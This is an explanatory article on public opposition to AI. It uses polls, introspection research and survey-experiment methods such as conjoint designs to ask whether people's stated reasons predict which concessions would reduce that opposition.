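# Do people's stated reasons for opposing AI predict which concessions reduce that opposition?

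## What reasons do people give for opposing AI, and what counts as a concession?

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from general unease about the technology to rejection of a particular use or a campaign against a particular building. When asked why, people usually say that AI will take jobs, that it enriches a few companies, that nobody asked their permission, or that it is dangerous. Companies, lawmakers and local officials often take these reasons at face value and offer something in return, such as a safety law, a retraining fund or a payment to a town. Whether such concessions reduce opposition depends on how people's stated reasons relate to their attitudes, which is not obvious.

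In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about a new poll, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, gave the loss of jobs, including his own, as his first concern about AI. He imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. A law requiring a human driver in every truck should remove most of his unease if it comes from the threat to jobs. But Theusch also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines kill people, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The law would address neither of those worries. We can't tell from his remarks how much of his unease it would remove, and the same is true of almost any reason a person gives to a pollster.

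### Reasons, drivers and concessions

A *stated reason* is what a person says when asked why they oppose AI, either in their own words or by picking from a list. A *driver* is a belief or feeling that would change the person's opposition if it changed. Theusch's stated reason is job loss, which is also a driver if removing the threat to jobs would change his opposition. A person can sincerely give a reason and still misjudge how much it affects their opposition.

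A *concession* is a change in how companies or governments build, own, regulate or pay for AI, which they offer to meet an objection. Examples include a safety law, a job guarantee and a share of the profits. Advertising AI as safe does not count, because it changes only what people believe. If such a campaign lowered opposition, that would be little evidence about the effect of actually meeting the objection.

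A concession also has to be believable. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in September 2026. A promise from those leaders to protect jobs could therefore fail to persuade even people who really do oppose AI because of jobs. So a concession's failure to change minds is, alone, weak evidence that the objection was a pretext.

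A *conditional opponent* is someone whose opposition would fall if some feature of the technology or its governance changed. An *absolute opponent* says that no benefit or reduction in risk would change their opposition, often out of moral conviction. The second definition is based on what people say rather than how they would actually respond, so an absolute opponent may later change their mind.

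Much current opposition to AI sounds conditional. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered four views of what US companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it. However, we can't infer from these answers that respondents would accept AI once their conditions were met.

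### How widespread the opposition is, and what people oppose

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, however pollsters ask. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys that drew respondents at random. Roser left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

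The five surveys lean the same way but by very different margins, and much of the difference comes from which answers they offered. In June 2026, Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% did. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which reports a February survey, and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* also allowed a middle answer. The Quinnipiac University Poll and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) made people choose a side.

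| Poll | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Effect on the US over 10 years | 42% | 17% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | More harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 53% | 34% | None |
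| ABC News, October 2026 | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | None |

The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%. Many people who call AI good for society when they have to choose would presumably pick a middle answer if they could, as would some who call it bad. Fewer people are firmly hostile than the headline figures suggest. ABC News put the share who think AI is "extremely bad" for society at 17%, against 2% for "extremely good".

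In Pew Research Center's yearly surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, although AI systems have changed enormously in that time.

Some people object to the speed of AI development, and they may not oppose AI itself. The polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say too fast.

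All these figures concern AI in general, but a person may feel differently about a particular use of it. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a March 2026 Quinnipiac survey in which 80% said they would not take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. When asked about medical scans and told to assume that the AI had proved more accurate, 81% wanted an AI and a human doctor together, 14% wanted the human alone, and 3% wanted the AI alone.

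People may also oppose the companies that use AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Gallup and Bentley University survey in which only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Someone in the other 73% might welcome the same system from a hospital or a university. Others oppose nearby facilities, especially data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres, according to ABC News. A concession that addresses one of these objections may not address the others. Cheaper electricity might persuade a town to accept a data centre without improving anyone's opinion of AI, and a law on AI supervisors would do nothing for people who live beside the data centre.

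### Four families of reasons

Most of the reasons people give for opposing AI concern jobs, risk, profit or consent. Each seems to call for its own kind of concession, but the match is less exact than it first appears.

Nearly eight in ten respondents to the Gallup and Bentley survey expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, while 6% expected an increase. A Quinnipiac University poll in March had found that seven in ten expected fewer jobs. The matching concession is some form of worker protection, such as guaranteed work, paid retraining or limits on replacing employees. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. But an expectation of job losses counts as a reason, in the sense used here, only if the person opposes AI because of it.

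People who cite "risk" as a reason for opposing AI may have very different fears. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about harm from AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. Safety standards seem the natural concession, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent ones even if that slowed development. But a standard that stops criminals from misusing a model may do nothing to keep a model under its operators' control, so a single safety law could address one person's concern about risk but not another's.

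The profit objection holds that the gains go to people who are already rich while others bear the costs. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reported that, in a YouGov poll for The Economist, Americans expected high earners and technology giants to benefit and low-paid workers to suffer. Taxes on AI profits, public ownership or a dividend for every citizen would seem to address this objection. Objections of this kind divide the parties more than objections about jobs do. ABC News found that 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality.

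Consent is the hardest family of reasons to define, because people may object that a company took their data or creative work without asking, or that the public had no say in whether to build the technology. Majorities told Pew Research Center that AI will put their personal information at risk. Requiring companies to get permission before using someone's data would address the narrower complaint. Addressing the broader one would take a vote, or at least a right to refuse. Theusch's remark about having no control fits under consent as well as it does under risk.

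The families also overlap. A worker who fears for a job may fear losing income, which a dividend would help with, or losing a trade, which it would not. Some objections fit none of the four families. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 64.4% that it will make it too hard to say what is human. It is hard to think of a safety standard or a payment that would resolve either concern.

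### Rankings depend on the question

Which family of reasons comes first depends heavily on the question. All the poll questions above offered fixed answers, and the order still varies from one list to another. On the ABC News list, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, 54% that it would increase inequality and 33% that it would cause human extinction. Jobs come second there and extinction last, although 73% expressed concern on the Quinnipiac question about survival. That figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned, which is a much lower bar than rating the danger a high risk.

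*What concerns people about AI?*, a report by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, gives different results from a longer list of concerns. In an October 2025 study, 403 US participants rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The top three were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, all of which involve people misusing AI. Jobs came fourth, concentration of power fifth, plagiarism of human work ninth, inequality eleventh and superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in every field, thirteenth. Many neighbouring ranks are too close to separate statistically, and the participants were volunteers, so the exact order is not very reliable, but the top three clearly ranked above everything from fifth place down. The list left out the environmental effects of data centres, so the study can't show how much those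 concern people.

The study's more useful finding is that all 16 concerns correlated positively with one another. The average correlation was 0.48, so participants who worried a lot about deepfakes tended to worry a lot about jobs and weapons too. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers, one dominant factor accounted for about half of the variation across the concerns. This could mean that people have a general attitude to AI and express it through whichever concern they are asked about. The same pattern would also appear if some people choose high numbers on any scale, or if a single belief, such as that nobody can hold AI companies to account, makes every harm seem more likely. The other half of the variation could still reflect specific worries.

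The study also found that 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. The national polls show the same pattern, with 57% telling ABC News that AI was bad for society and 49% that it was bad for them personally. An offer that protects the individual objector, such as a guarantee of their job, may therefore not address most of the stated worry.

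The study included an experiment on whether more information changes people's concern. About half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer text raised average concern by 0.14 points on the five-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. Travis M. suggested that participants already had settled views, or were too worried to become more so, or that values drive concern as much as facts do. The experiment only added detail about harms, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a concession that removed one.

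Respondents in these surveys did not have to come up with their own reasons, and no poll tested the effect of this by giving half its sample an open question and the other half a list. The closest available comparison is between agreeing with a worry and ranking it against other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, a magazine. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone in the first group left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" overstates this result, since a voter may think the danger is real and also think that voting can do nothing about it. But if people endorse a worry when asked and seldom raise it themselves, it is an unreliable guide to which concessions they would accept.

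Interviews come closer to open answers. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a US think tank that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, describes a tendency to see AI as opposed to humankind. People who think this way easily come to fear that AI will replace workers and make everyone lazier, duller and worse at relationships. The profit objection was much weaker. People tended to treat technology as neutral and to blame whoever misused it, rather than the companies or the market behind it. By contrast, the 54% in the ABC News poll saw a high risk of inequality when it was included in a list. FrameWorks reports themes but no counts, and its fieldwork ended in 2024, so opinion of the companies may have worsened since.

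The same project tested whether people adopt a reason when they are given it. In three online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, FrameWorks Institute randomly assigned 7,867 US adults to read a short message or none, then asked about their beliefs and their support for regulation. Some messages argued that the system puts corporate earnings above the public interest, and others that companies gather personal data without people's full knowledge or agreement. The charted effects are modest. A message that AI echoes society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75 percent over the group that read nothing. When the message added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, the gain was 6.5 percent. The charts cover beliefs about bias and about AI's need for humans, not opposition to AI, so they are better evidence that a few sentences can teach people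 a reason than that the reason affects their position on AI.

By contrast, some participants in the FrameWorks interviews and focus groups had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. They seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness, although the danger that safety researchers describe does not depend on consciousness. A fear that one sentence can calm may have had little effect on their overall attitude toward AI, or it may have had a larger effect and they came away with a better opinion of AI.

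### Three possibilities

The polls fit three accounts of what a stated reason is, and each account makes a different prediction about concessions.

The reason people give for opposing AI may be what causes their opposition. If so, a trucker who opposes AI because of jobs would drop most of that opposition if given a job guarantee they believed. The same guarantee would do little for a neighbour who objects over privacy.

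A stated reason may instead be one of several causes of a person's opposition. This is the most natural reading of Theusch's remarks, which put job loss first and a sense of helplessness close behind. A job guarantee would then reduce opposition somewhat, but perhaps not enough to turn an opponent into a supporter. That might take both protection for workers and a public say over AI.

A stated reason may also justify an attitude that has another source, such as distrust of technology companies, party loyalty or a feeling that AI is an affront to human beings. The single strong factor in the Clearer Thinking study is compatible with this account, and so is a shift in opinion between 2023 and 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45%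 to 44%. Liberals may have met better arguments, or they may have adopted a fear that had come to suit their side. If the second explanation is right, much of their opposition would remain even if a law removed the danger, and they would soon give another reason for it.

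## How can researchers tell whether a stated reason drives an attitude?

Psychologists have disagreed for half a century about whether people know what shapes their attitudes. If people do know, researchers could choose between the three accounts simply by asking opponents of AI whether a job guarantee or a safety law would change their minds.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually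 everyone said no.

People also credit influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved they were, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who had not read it wrongly predicted that it would have moved them more. A pollster who asks people whether a job guarantee would change their view of AI is asking for much the same kind of prediction.

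Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain a judgment, they report what would plausibly cause such a judgment rather than recalling how they reached it. On this view, an opponent of AI who cites jobs may be describing why people in general might oppose AI, rather than what led to their own opposition.

In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. His accent, looks and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students denied that disliking the teacher had affected their view of his accent. They said the accent had made them like him less, which was the reverse of what had happened. People who dislike AI for some other reason could similarly come to find each of its harms more alarming,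 and then sincerely name one of those harms as the reason for their dislike.

These studies don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected subjects to make mistakes, and they acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics objected that the two had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one related experiment found that its subjects had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause.

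Recent evidence is more favourable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine features, and afterwards participants said how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes used a single feature, so they only had to name it. Excluding everyone who used a single feature, in all three studies, lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other participants who saw all of a person's choices guessed the weights less accurately than the person reported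 them, so people were probably doing more than inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Home-hunters saw nine noticeable and plausible features, while people don't think of a stocking's position as a sign of quality. We should therefore expect people to be fairly good at saying whether they care more about jobs or electricity prices when they compare concrete proposals, but worse at noticing the effects of party loyalty or a general dislike of technology companies. Most opponents of AI have also never made 100 choices between AI policies, so they have less experience to draw on when explaining their preferences than Morris's participants did.

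### Reasons that come after the verdict

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a related argument about moral judgments. He asked people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the false explanations that people sincerely give, reports that most participants said it was wrong and then struggled to say why. Some argued that it would damage the siblings' relationship, although the story says they felt closer. Haidt called this inability to find a reason "moral dumbfounding". According to *Just wrong?*, he interpreted it as evidence that a moral verdict appears suddenly in a person's mind, without any awareness of having weighed evidence.

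If opposition to AI works like this, meeting the stated objections would do little to reduce it. But the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* traces it to an unpublished manuscript about an experiment with University of Virginia undergraduates. The students also judged a story about cannibalism and decided whether to drink juice into which someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach. Haidt and his colleagues predicted that the students would reject these things but be unable to explain why. For comparison, they included a dilemma about stealing to save a loved one's life, where they expected the students to weigh the arguments.

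Participants may not have believed that the siblings would come to no harm. If so, fear of harm was a real reason for their condemnation, and the story's reassurances failed to remove it. An opponent of AI could likewise disbelieve a company's promise that nobody will lose their job. The story also ruled out harm for every participant. Without a comparison group that read a version with the harms left in, we can't tell how much condemnation the reassurances prevented.

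*Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of this research, adds that most evidence of people reasoning towards a conclusion they favour concerns judgments about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are, while moral judgments often concern strangers. But it also reports that people who see an issue in moral terms treat trade-offs as impermissible, and that their moral judgments can bias how fair they think a procedure was. This matters for objections about consent, since someone who thinks AI is wrong may judge a public vote on it unfair because it went against their view, and a better voting procedure would not reassure them.

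### Direct questions and correlations

Asking people for their reasons is still useful. Open questions let people raise objections the researcher never thought of, and asking is the cheapest way to learn what they want a government or company to address. But a direct question can't show how much their opposition would fall if someone met their objections.

Researchers can avoid asking about causes by measuring people's worries and their opposition separately, then using regression to see which worries go with opposition. A simple version is:

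opposition = a + b₁ × (worry about jobs) + b₂ × (worry about risk) + b₃ × (worry about profit) + error

Here b₁ is how much more opposed people are, on average, for each extra point of worry about jobs, among people whose other worries are the same. A large b₁ could mean that worry about jobs is an important driver of opposition, but it could also mean that people who already disliked AI rated the threat to jobs as more serious, just as the students rated the cold teacher's accent more harshly. The concerns in the Clearer Thinking study are also correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Regressions used to explain opposition to data centres have the same problems.

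In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments on members of the public and political elites. They found that changing one opinion did not necessarily change related ones, even among people whose opinions formed a consistent pattern. So even if job worries correlate strongly with opposition to AI, relieving those worries may not reduce the opposition. Regression is a reasonable way to choose which concessions to test, but it can't replace testing them.

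### Change questions

A *change question* asks people whether some fact or condition would make them more or less supportive. This approach seems direct, and pollsters use it often. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found nearly 200 examples in US polls from 2017 and 2018 alone.

While the Republican Roy Moore was running for the Senate in Alabama, several women accused him of sexual misconduct against them when they were minors. A pollster asked 575 registered voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock doubt that the allegations attracted these voters, and think many were saying they supported Moore anyway. They call this *response substitution*, which means answering a different question from the one asked. People use a question about whether their support has changed to express their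 overall opinion.

Some people may use a question about attitude change to express their overall opinion. To test this, researchers asked some respondents for that opinion first. Those respondents were 10 percentage points less likely to report any change, because fewer of them needed the change question to say what they thought.

To see how wrong change questions could be, Graham and Coppock compared them with experiments in which some people received a piece of information and others did not. In one case, the information was that a Democratic colleague had accused Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, of sexual harassment. When asked the change question, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, and 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, however, Republicans who read about the accusation rated their support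 2.01 points lower on a seven-point scale than Republicans who did not. Democrats' support hardly differed, because most of them were never going to vote for Cornish and had little support to withdraw.

Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the change questions gave the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons, while guessing at random would get about ten wrong. Some of the true effects were close to zero, where the direction is partly luck, but the Cornish result was a large error about which party had moved.

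Graham and Coppock's alternative is the *counterfactual format*, which uses two questions. For an event that people already know about, the pollster asks for their current opinion and then how they would have answered if they had not known. For a concession that does not exist yet, the pollster asks for their current opinion and then has them imagine that the concession exists. A pollster could ask "How strongly do you support or oppose AI?" and then "Imagine that the law guaranteed a job to anyone whom AI replaced. How would you answer the same question?" The difference between the answers is the change that the person expects.

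The counterfactual format gave the wrong direction in 3 of the 20 comparisons. The original paper reported that neither estimate differed detectably from zero in any of the three, but a correction note, *Errata*, reduces the number of such cases to two. The third was Cornish again. Democrats thought the accusation had lowered their support by 0.49 points, but the experiment found no fall. Republicans guessed a fall of 1.07 points, about half the measured fall, but this format did identify the party that had moved more.

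People's guesses differed significantly from the experimental result in 6 of the 20 comparisons, so the counterfactual format is no substitute for an experiment. Its success rate is also slightly inflated, because the guesses and the experimental estimates share some of the same answers, which makes them more likely to agree. A later test, described in SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, concerned a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. The counterfactual format showed 17% of respondents as more concerned, compared with 39% for a change question. SurveyMonkey took the smaller figure as the more accurate one. That is likely given Graham and Coppock's results, but there was no experimental benchmark to confirm it.

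A change question about AI is open to the same distortion. A firm opponent asked "Would a job guarantee make you more or less supportive of AI?" may say "no difference" to signal opposition to AI, even if a real guarantee would soften their view. A supporter may say "more" to signal support. The poll would then overstate both the number of opponents a guarantee would not sway and the guarantee's effect on supporters.

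### Randomised vignettes

A *vignette* is a short description of a situation. In a randomised vignette experiment, a researcher might have half of the respondents read about a plan to introduce AI in offices, and the other half read about the same plan with a job guarantee. Everyone then says whether they oppose the plan they read about. If 60% oppose it without the guarantee and 50% oppose it with the guarantee, the guarantee cut opposition by 10 percentage points. Chance decides who reads which version, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Respondents don't have to know why they hold their opinion or guess how it would change.

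Vignette experiments can mislead researchers because people may read more into a vignette than the researcher put there. A job guarantee might suggest that the government has AI companies under control, which could reassure someone who never worried about jobs. The researcher would correctly conclude that the guarantee reduced opposition but could easily be wrong about why. Testing many concessions one at a time also requires many respondents.

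### Conjoint experiments

A *conjoint experiment* varies several features of a proposal at once. Respondents usually see two proposals side by side in a table, with a row for each feature. For AI, the rows might cover jobs, profits, safety checks and who makes the decisions. A computer sets the content of each row at random. Respondents choose between the proposals, or accept or reject each one, then repeat the task with a new pair. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto made the method popular in political science with *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (2014), and researchers have since used it to study AI policy, including in a seven-country experiment.

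The results usually take one of two forms. The *marginal mean* of a feature is the average rating, or share of times chosen, of all the proposals that contain it. If respondents accept or reject each proposal, the formula is:

marginal mean of a feature = (times respondents accepted a proposal with the feature) ÷ (times they saw a proposal with the feature)

The *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) is the average change in acceptance when one version of a feature replaces another and everything else varies at random. When the computer draws each feature independently, it is the difference between two marginal means:

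AMCE = (marginal mean of the new version) − (marginal mean of the baseline version)

Suppose that a conjoint has only two features and that respondents see every combination equally often. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| | Company keeps the profits | Public shares the profits | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job guarantee | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Job guarantee | 40% | 48% | 44% |
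| Marginal mean | 30% | 42% | |

The AMCE of the job guarantee is 44 − 28 = 16 points, and the AMCE of sharing the profits is 42 − 30 = 12 points. The guarantee adds 20 points when the company keeps the profits but only 12 when the public shares them, and its AMCE is the average of the two. The AMCE therefore depends on how often the researcher shows each kind of proposal. If three-quarters of the proposals shared the profits, the same opinions would give the guarantee an AMCE of 14 points.

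### What conjoints can miss

Many conjoint experiments make respondents choose one of two proposals, even if they dislike both, so half of all proposals win by design. Someone who rejects AI completely may consistently pick the proposal with a job guarantee. The researcher would correctly find that the guarantee matters a great deal to this person, but might wrongly conclude that it would win them over. For a study of opposition, it's better to let people accept or reject each proposal.

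Forced choice also affects the size of the estimates. Ganter (2023), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, criticises the AMCE because it depends on the make-up of the options as well as on people's preferences. If everyone always preferred a proposal with a job guarantee to one without, and half of all proposals had one, the guarantee couldn't decide the choice in half of the pairs, because both proposals or neither would have it. A proposal with the guarantee would win 75% of the time and one without it 25%. The AMCE would therefore be 50 points, even though the guarantee decided every choice between proposals that differed on it.

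Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) suggest in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments* that researchers ask people to rank several proposals, because a single choice doesn't show how they order the rest. In experiments on election candidates and government budgets, ranking gave similar estimates to single choices, with standard errors 12–13% smaller when respondents ranked three options and up to 55% smaller when they ranked six. Robinson and colleagues recommend four options for most purposes, since longer rankings are harder to do consistently. Ranking lets researchers get the same precision from fewer respondents, but it doesn't show whether a person would accept any of the proposals, since people can rank four proposals they would all reject.

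Conjoint offers are also hypothetical. A respondent who sees "job guarantee: yes" in a table can take it as a fact, but in real life they would hear a promise from a company or a politician. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so the difference could be large. Researchers can partly address this by varying the source of the guarantee, so that some proposals have a guarantee from the company and others have one in law.

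The AMCE also averages over people who may disagree. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that it can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people mildly dislike public ownership of AI and 40% love it, and that including it in a proposal lowers acceptance by 5 points in the first group and raises it by 30 points in the second. The AMCE is 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 30 = 9 points, so public ownership looks popular although most people dislike it.

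Defenders of the AMCE reply that every average effect has this property, including those in medical trials, and that it's often a strength. In an election study, the AMCE is a trait's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, which depends on how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. Most voters might prefer a candidate who writes with the same hand as they do, but hardly any would vote on that basis, so the AMCE would be close to zero even though a count of preferences would make the trait look important.

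Both sides are right about different questions. The average is enough for an official who wants to know how far total opposition would fall, but not for one who wants to know whether most people would welcome a concession or whether some group's opposition would stay the same. Researchers can't estimate every individual's preferences, because each respondent judges too few proposals, but they can estimate the AMCE separately for groups, such as people who gave a particular reason for opposing AI.

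### A check against real votes

In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used Swiss citizenship referendums to check whether people's answers in these experiments match what they do. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant and then voted in secret. Because the researchers knew what the leaflets contained, they could estimate how much each characteristic had affected the vote.

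In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities. Respondents judged invented applicants who varied in seven characteristics, including country of origin, education and language skills. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five designs and compared 21 estimated effects with those in the real votes. They also gave one of the designs to a separate sample of university students and staff.

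| Design | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in short texts, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| One applicant in a short text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
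| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice (university sample) | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15–19 points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The paired table reproduced this gap almost exactly. The single text most resembled the leaflets in format but did not show the gap, perhaps because so many respondents accepted everyone without much thought. The gap was also missing in the university sample, so a conjoint on AI that recruits students may reveal little about truck drivers' views.

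People may not want to admit to discriminating by origin, which the Swiss constitution forbids. The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons, but presumably few would have volunteered "because he is Turkish". The conjoint experiment detected this discrimination, which is good evidence that the method can find drivers that stated reasons leave out.

The survey was much worse at predicting how many applicants the voters would reject. The best design implied that 21% would be rejected, but 37% were. The same weakness in a conjoint on AI would understate the remaining opposition, even if the researchers correctly identified the most effective concession.

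The Swiss case was also easier than AI in that both the voters and the survey respondents had a short list of facts and little reason to doubt them, while opponents of AI have to judge promises about the future. As Yamamoto told MIT News, "there are components of decision-making that don't exist in surveys."

### The reason-by-concession test

A conjoint or vignette experiment shows whether a concession reduces opposition. To find out whether stated reasons predict which concessions work, researchers must also ask people why they oppose AI. The *reason-by-concession test* then compares a concession's effect on people who gave the matching reason with its effect on people who did not.

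Suppose that a survey finds a large group of people who oppose AI and asks them why. Some weeks later, the researchers randomly assign half of them to a proposal with a job guarantee and the other half to the same proposal without one. The test is:

D = (N₁ − C₁) − (N₀ − C₀)

N is the percentage who oppose the proposal with no concession, and C is the percentage who oppose it with the concession. The subscript 1 marks people who gave the matching reason, and 0 marks everyone else. N₁ − C₁ is the fall in opposition among people who cited jobs, N₀ − C₀ is the fall among the others, and D is the difference between them. In a conjoint experiment, D is the difference between the two groups' AMCEs.

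These two sets of results are invented:

| | Cited jobs: no guarantee | Cited jobs: guarantee | Others: no guarantee | Others: guarantee | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 90% | 70% | 90% | 87% | 20 − 3 = 17 points |
| Result B | 90% | 78% | 90% | 79% | 12 − 11 = 1 point |

If half of the opponents cited jobs, the guarantee cuts total opposition by 11.5 points in both cases, so an ordinary vignette experiment could not distinguish them. But the stated reason predicts who will respond to the guarantee in result A and not in the other case.

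The difference matters when an official uses a poll to choose a concession. In result A, the guarantee would cut opposition by 6.4 points if 20% of opponents cited jobs and by 16.6 points if 80% did. In result B, the cuts would be 11.2 and 11.8 points, so the poll would barely help the official predict how well the guarantee would work.

We should expect result A if people's stated reasons cause their opposition. Result B is consistent with people using those reasons to justify an attitude that has another source, which the guarantee happens to affect, perhaps by suggesting that someone is in charge. But if the survey allowed only one reason, a more ordinary explanation for B is that many people who chose "risk" cared about jobs nearly as much. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people to rate every reason.

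A small D can also mean that the concession failed with everyone, so the researchers should ask respondents whether they believed in the guarantee.

A large D can have other explanations. People who cite jobs may be poorer than other opponents, and any offer of economic security might win them over. Researchers can check this by also testing a concession that does not match their stated reason, such as a safety law. If stated reasons are a good guide, the job guarantee should work best on people who cite jobs and the safety law on people who cite risk. The gap of some weeks between the two surveys also helps, because people who have just complained about jobs may feel they ought to respond to a job guarantee.

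The test needs a large sample. When the groups are of equal size, the standard error of D is twice that of the concession's overall effect, so detecting D takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. With 2,000 respondents and opinion fairly evenly split, the margin of error is about 4 points for the overall effect and about 9 points for D. A survey of that size would easily detect the 17 points in result A. But if it found a D of 1 point, the true figure could be as high as 10.

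## How much opposition to AI would no benefit change?

Some opponents of AI may not respond to a better or safer product, whatever reason they give for opposing it, and the size of this group limits what concessions can achieve. Suppose that 40% of the public opposes some use of AI, and that 60% of those opponents would keep their view however much good the technology did. Even a safety law that won over all the others would leave 24% of the public opposed. Mistaking the 60% for a share of the public would make this group look two and a half times as large as it is.

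### How many absolute opponents are there?

The psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and their colleagues tried to measure this group in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, and between 6% and 44% opposed a use outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents said their view did not depend on the risks and benefits. They also tended to say that a little of the practice would be as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong even where everybody accepted it. The researchers treat all three answers as signs of a moral motive, meaning that people see the practice as a matter of right and wrong rather than of costs and benefits.

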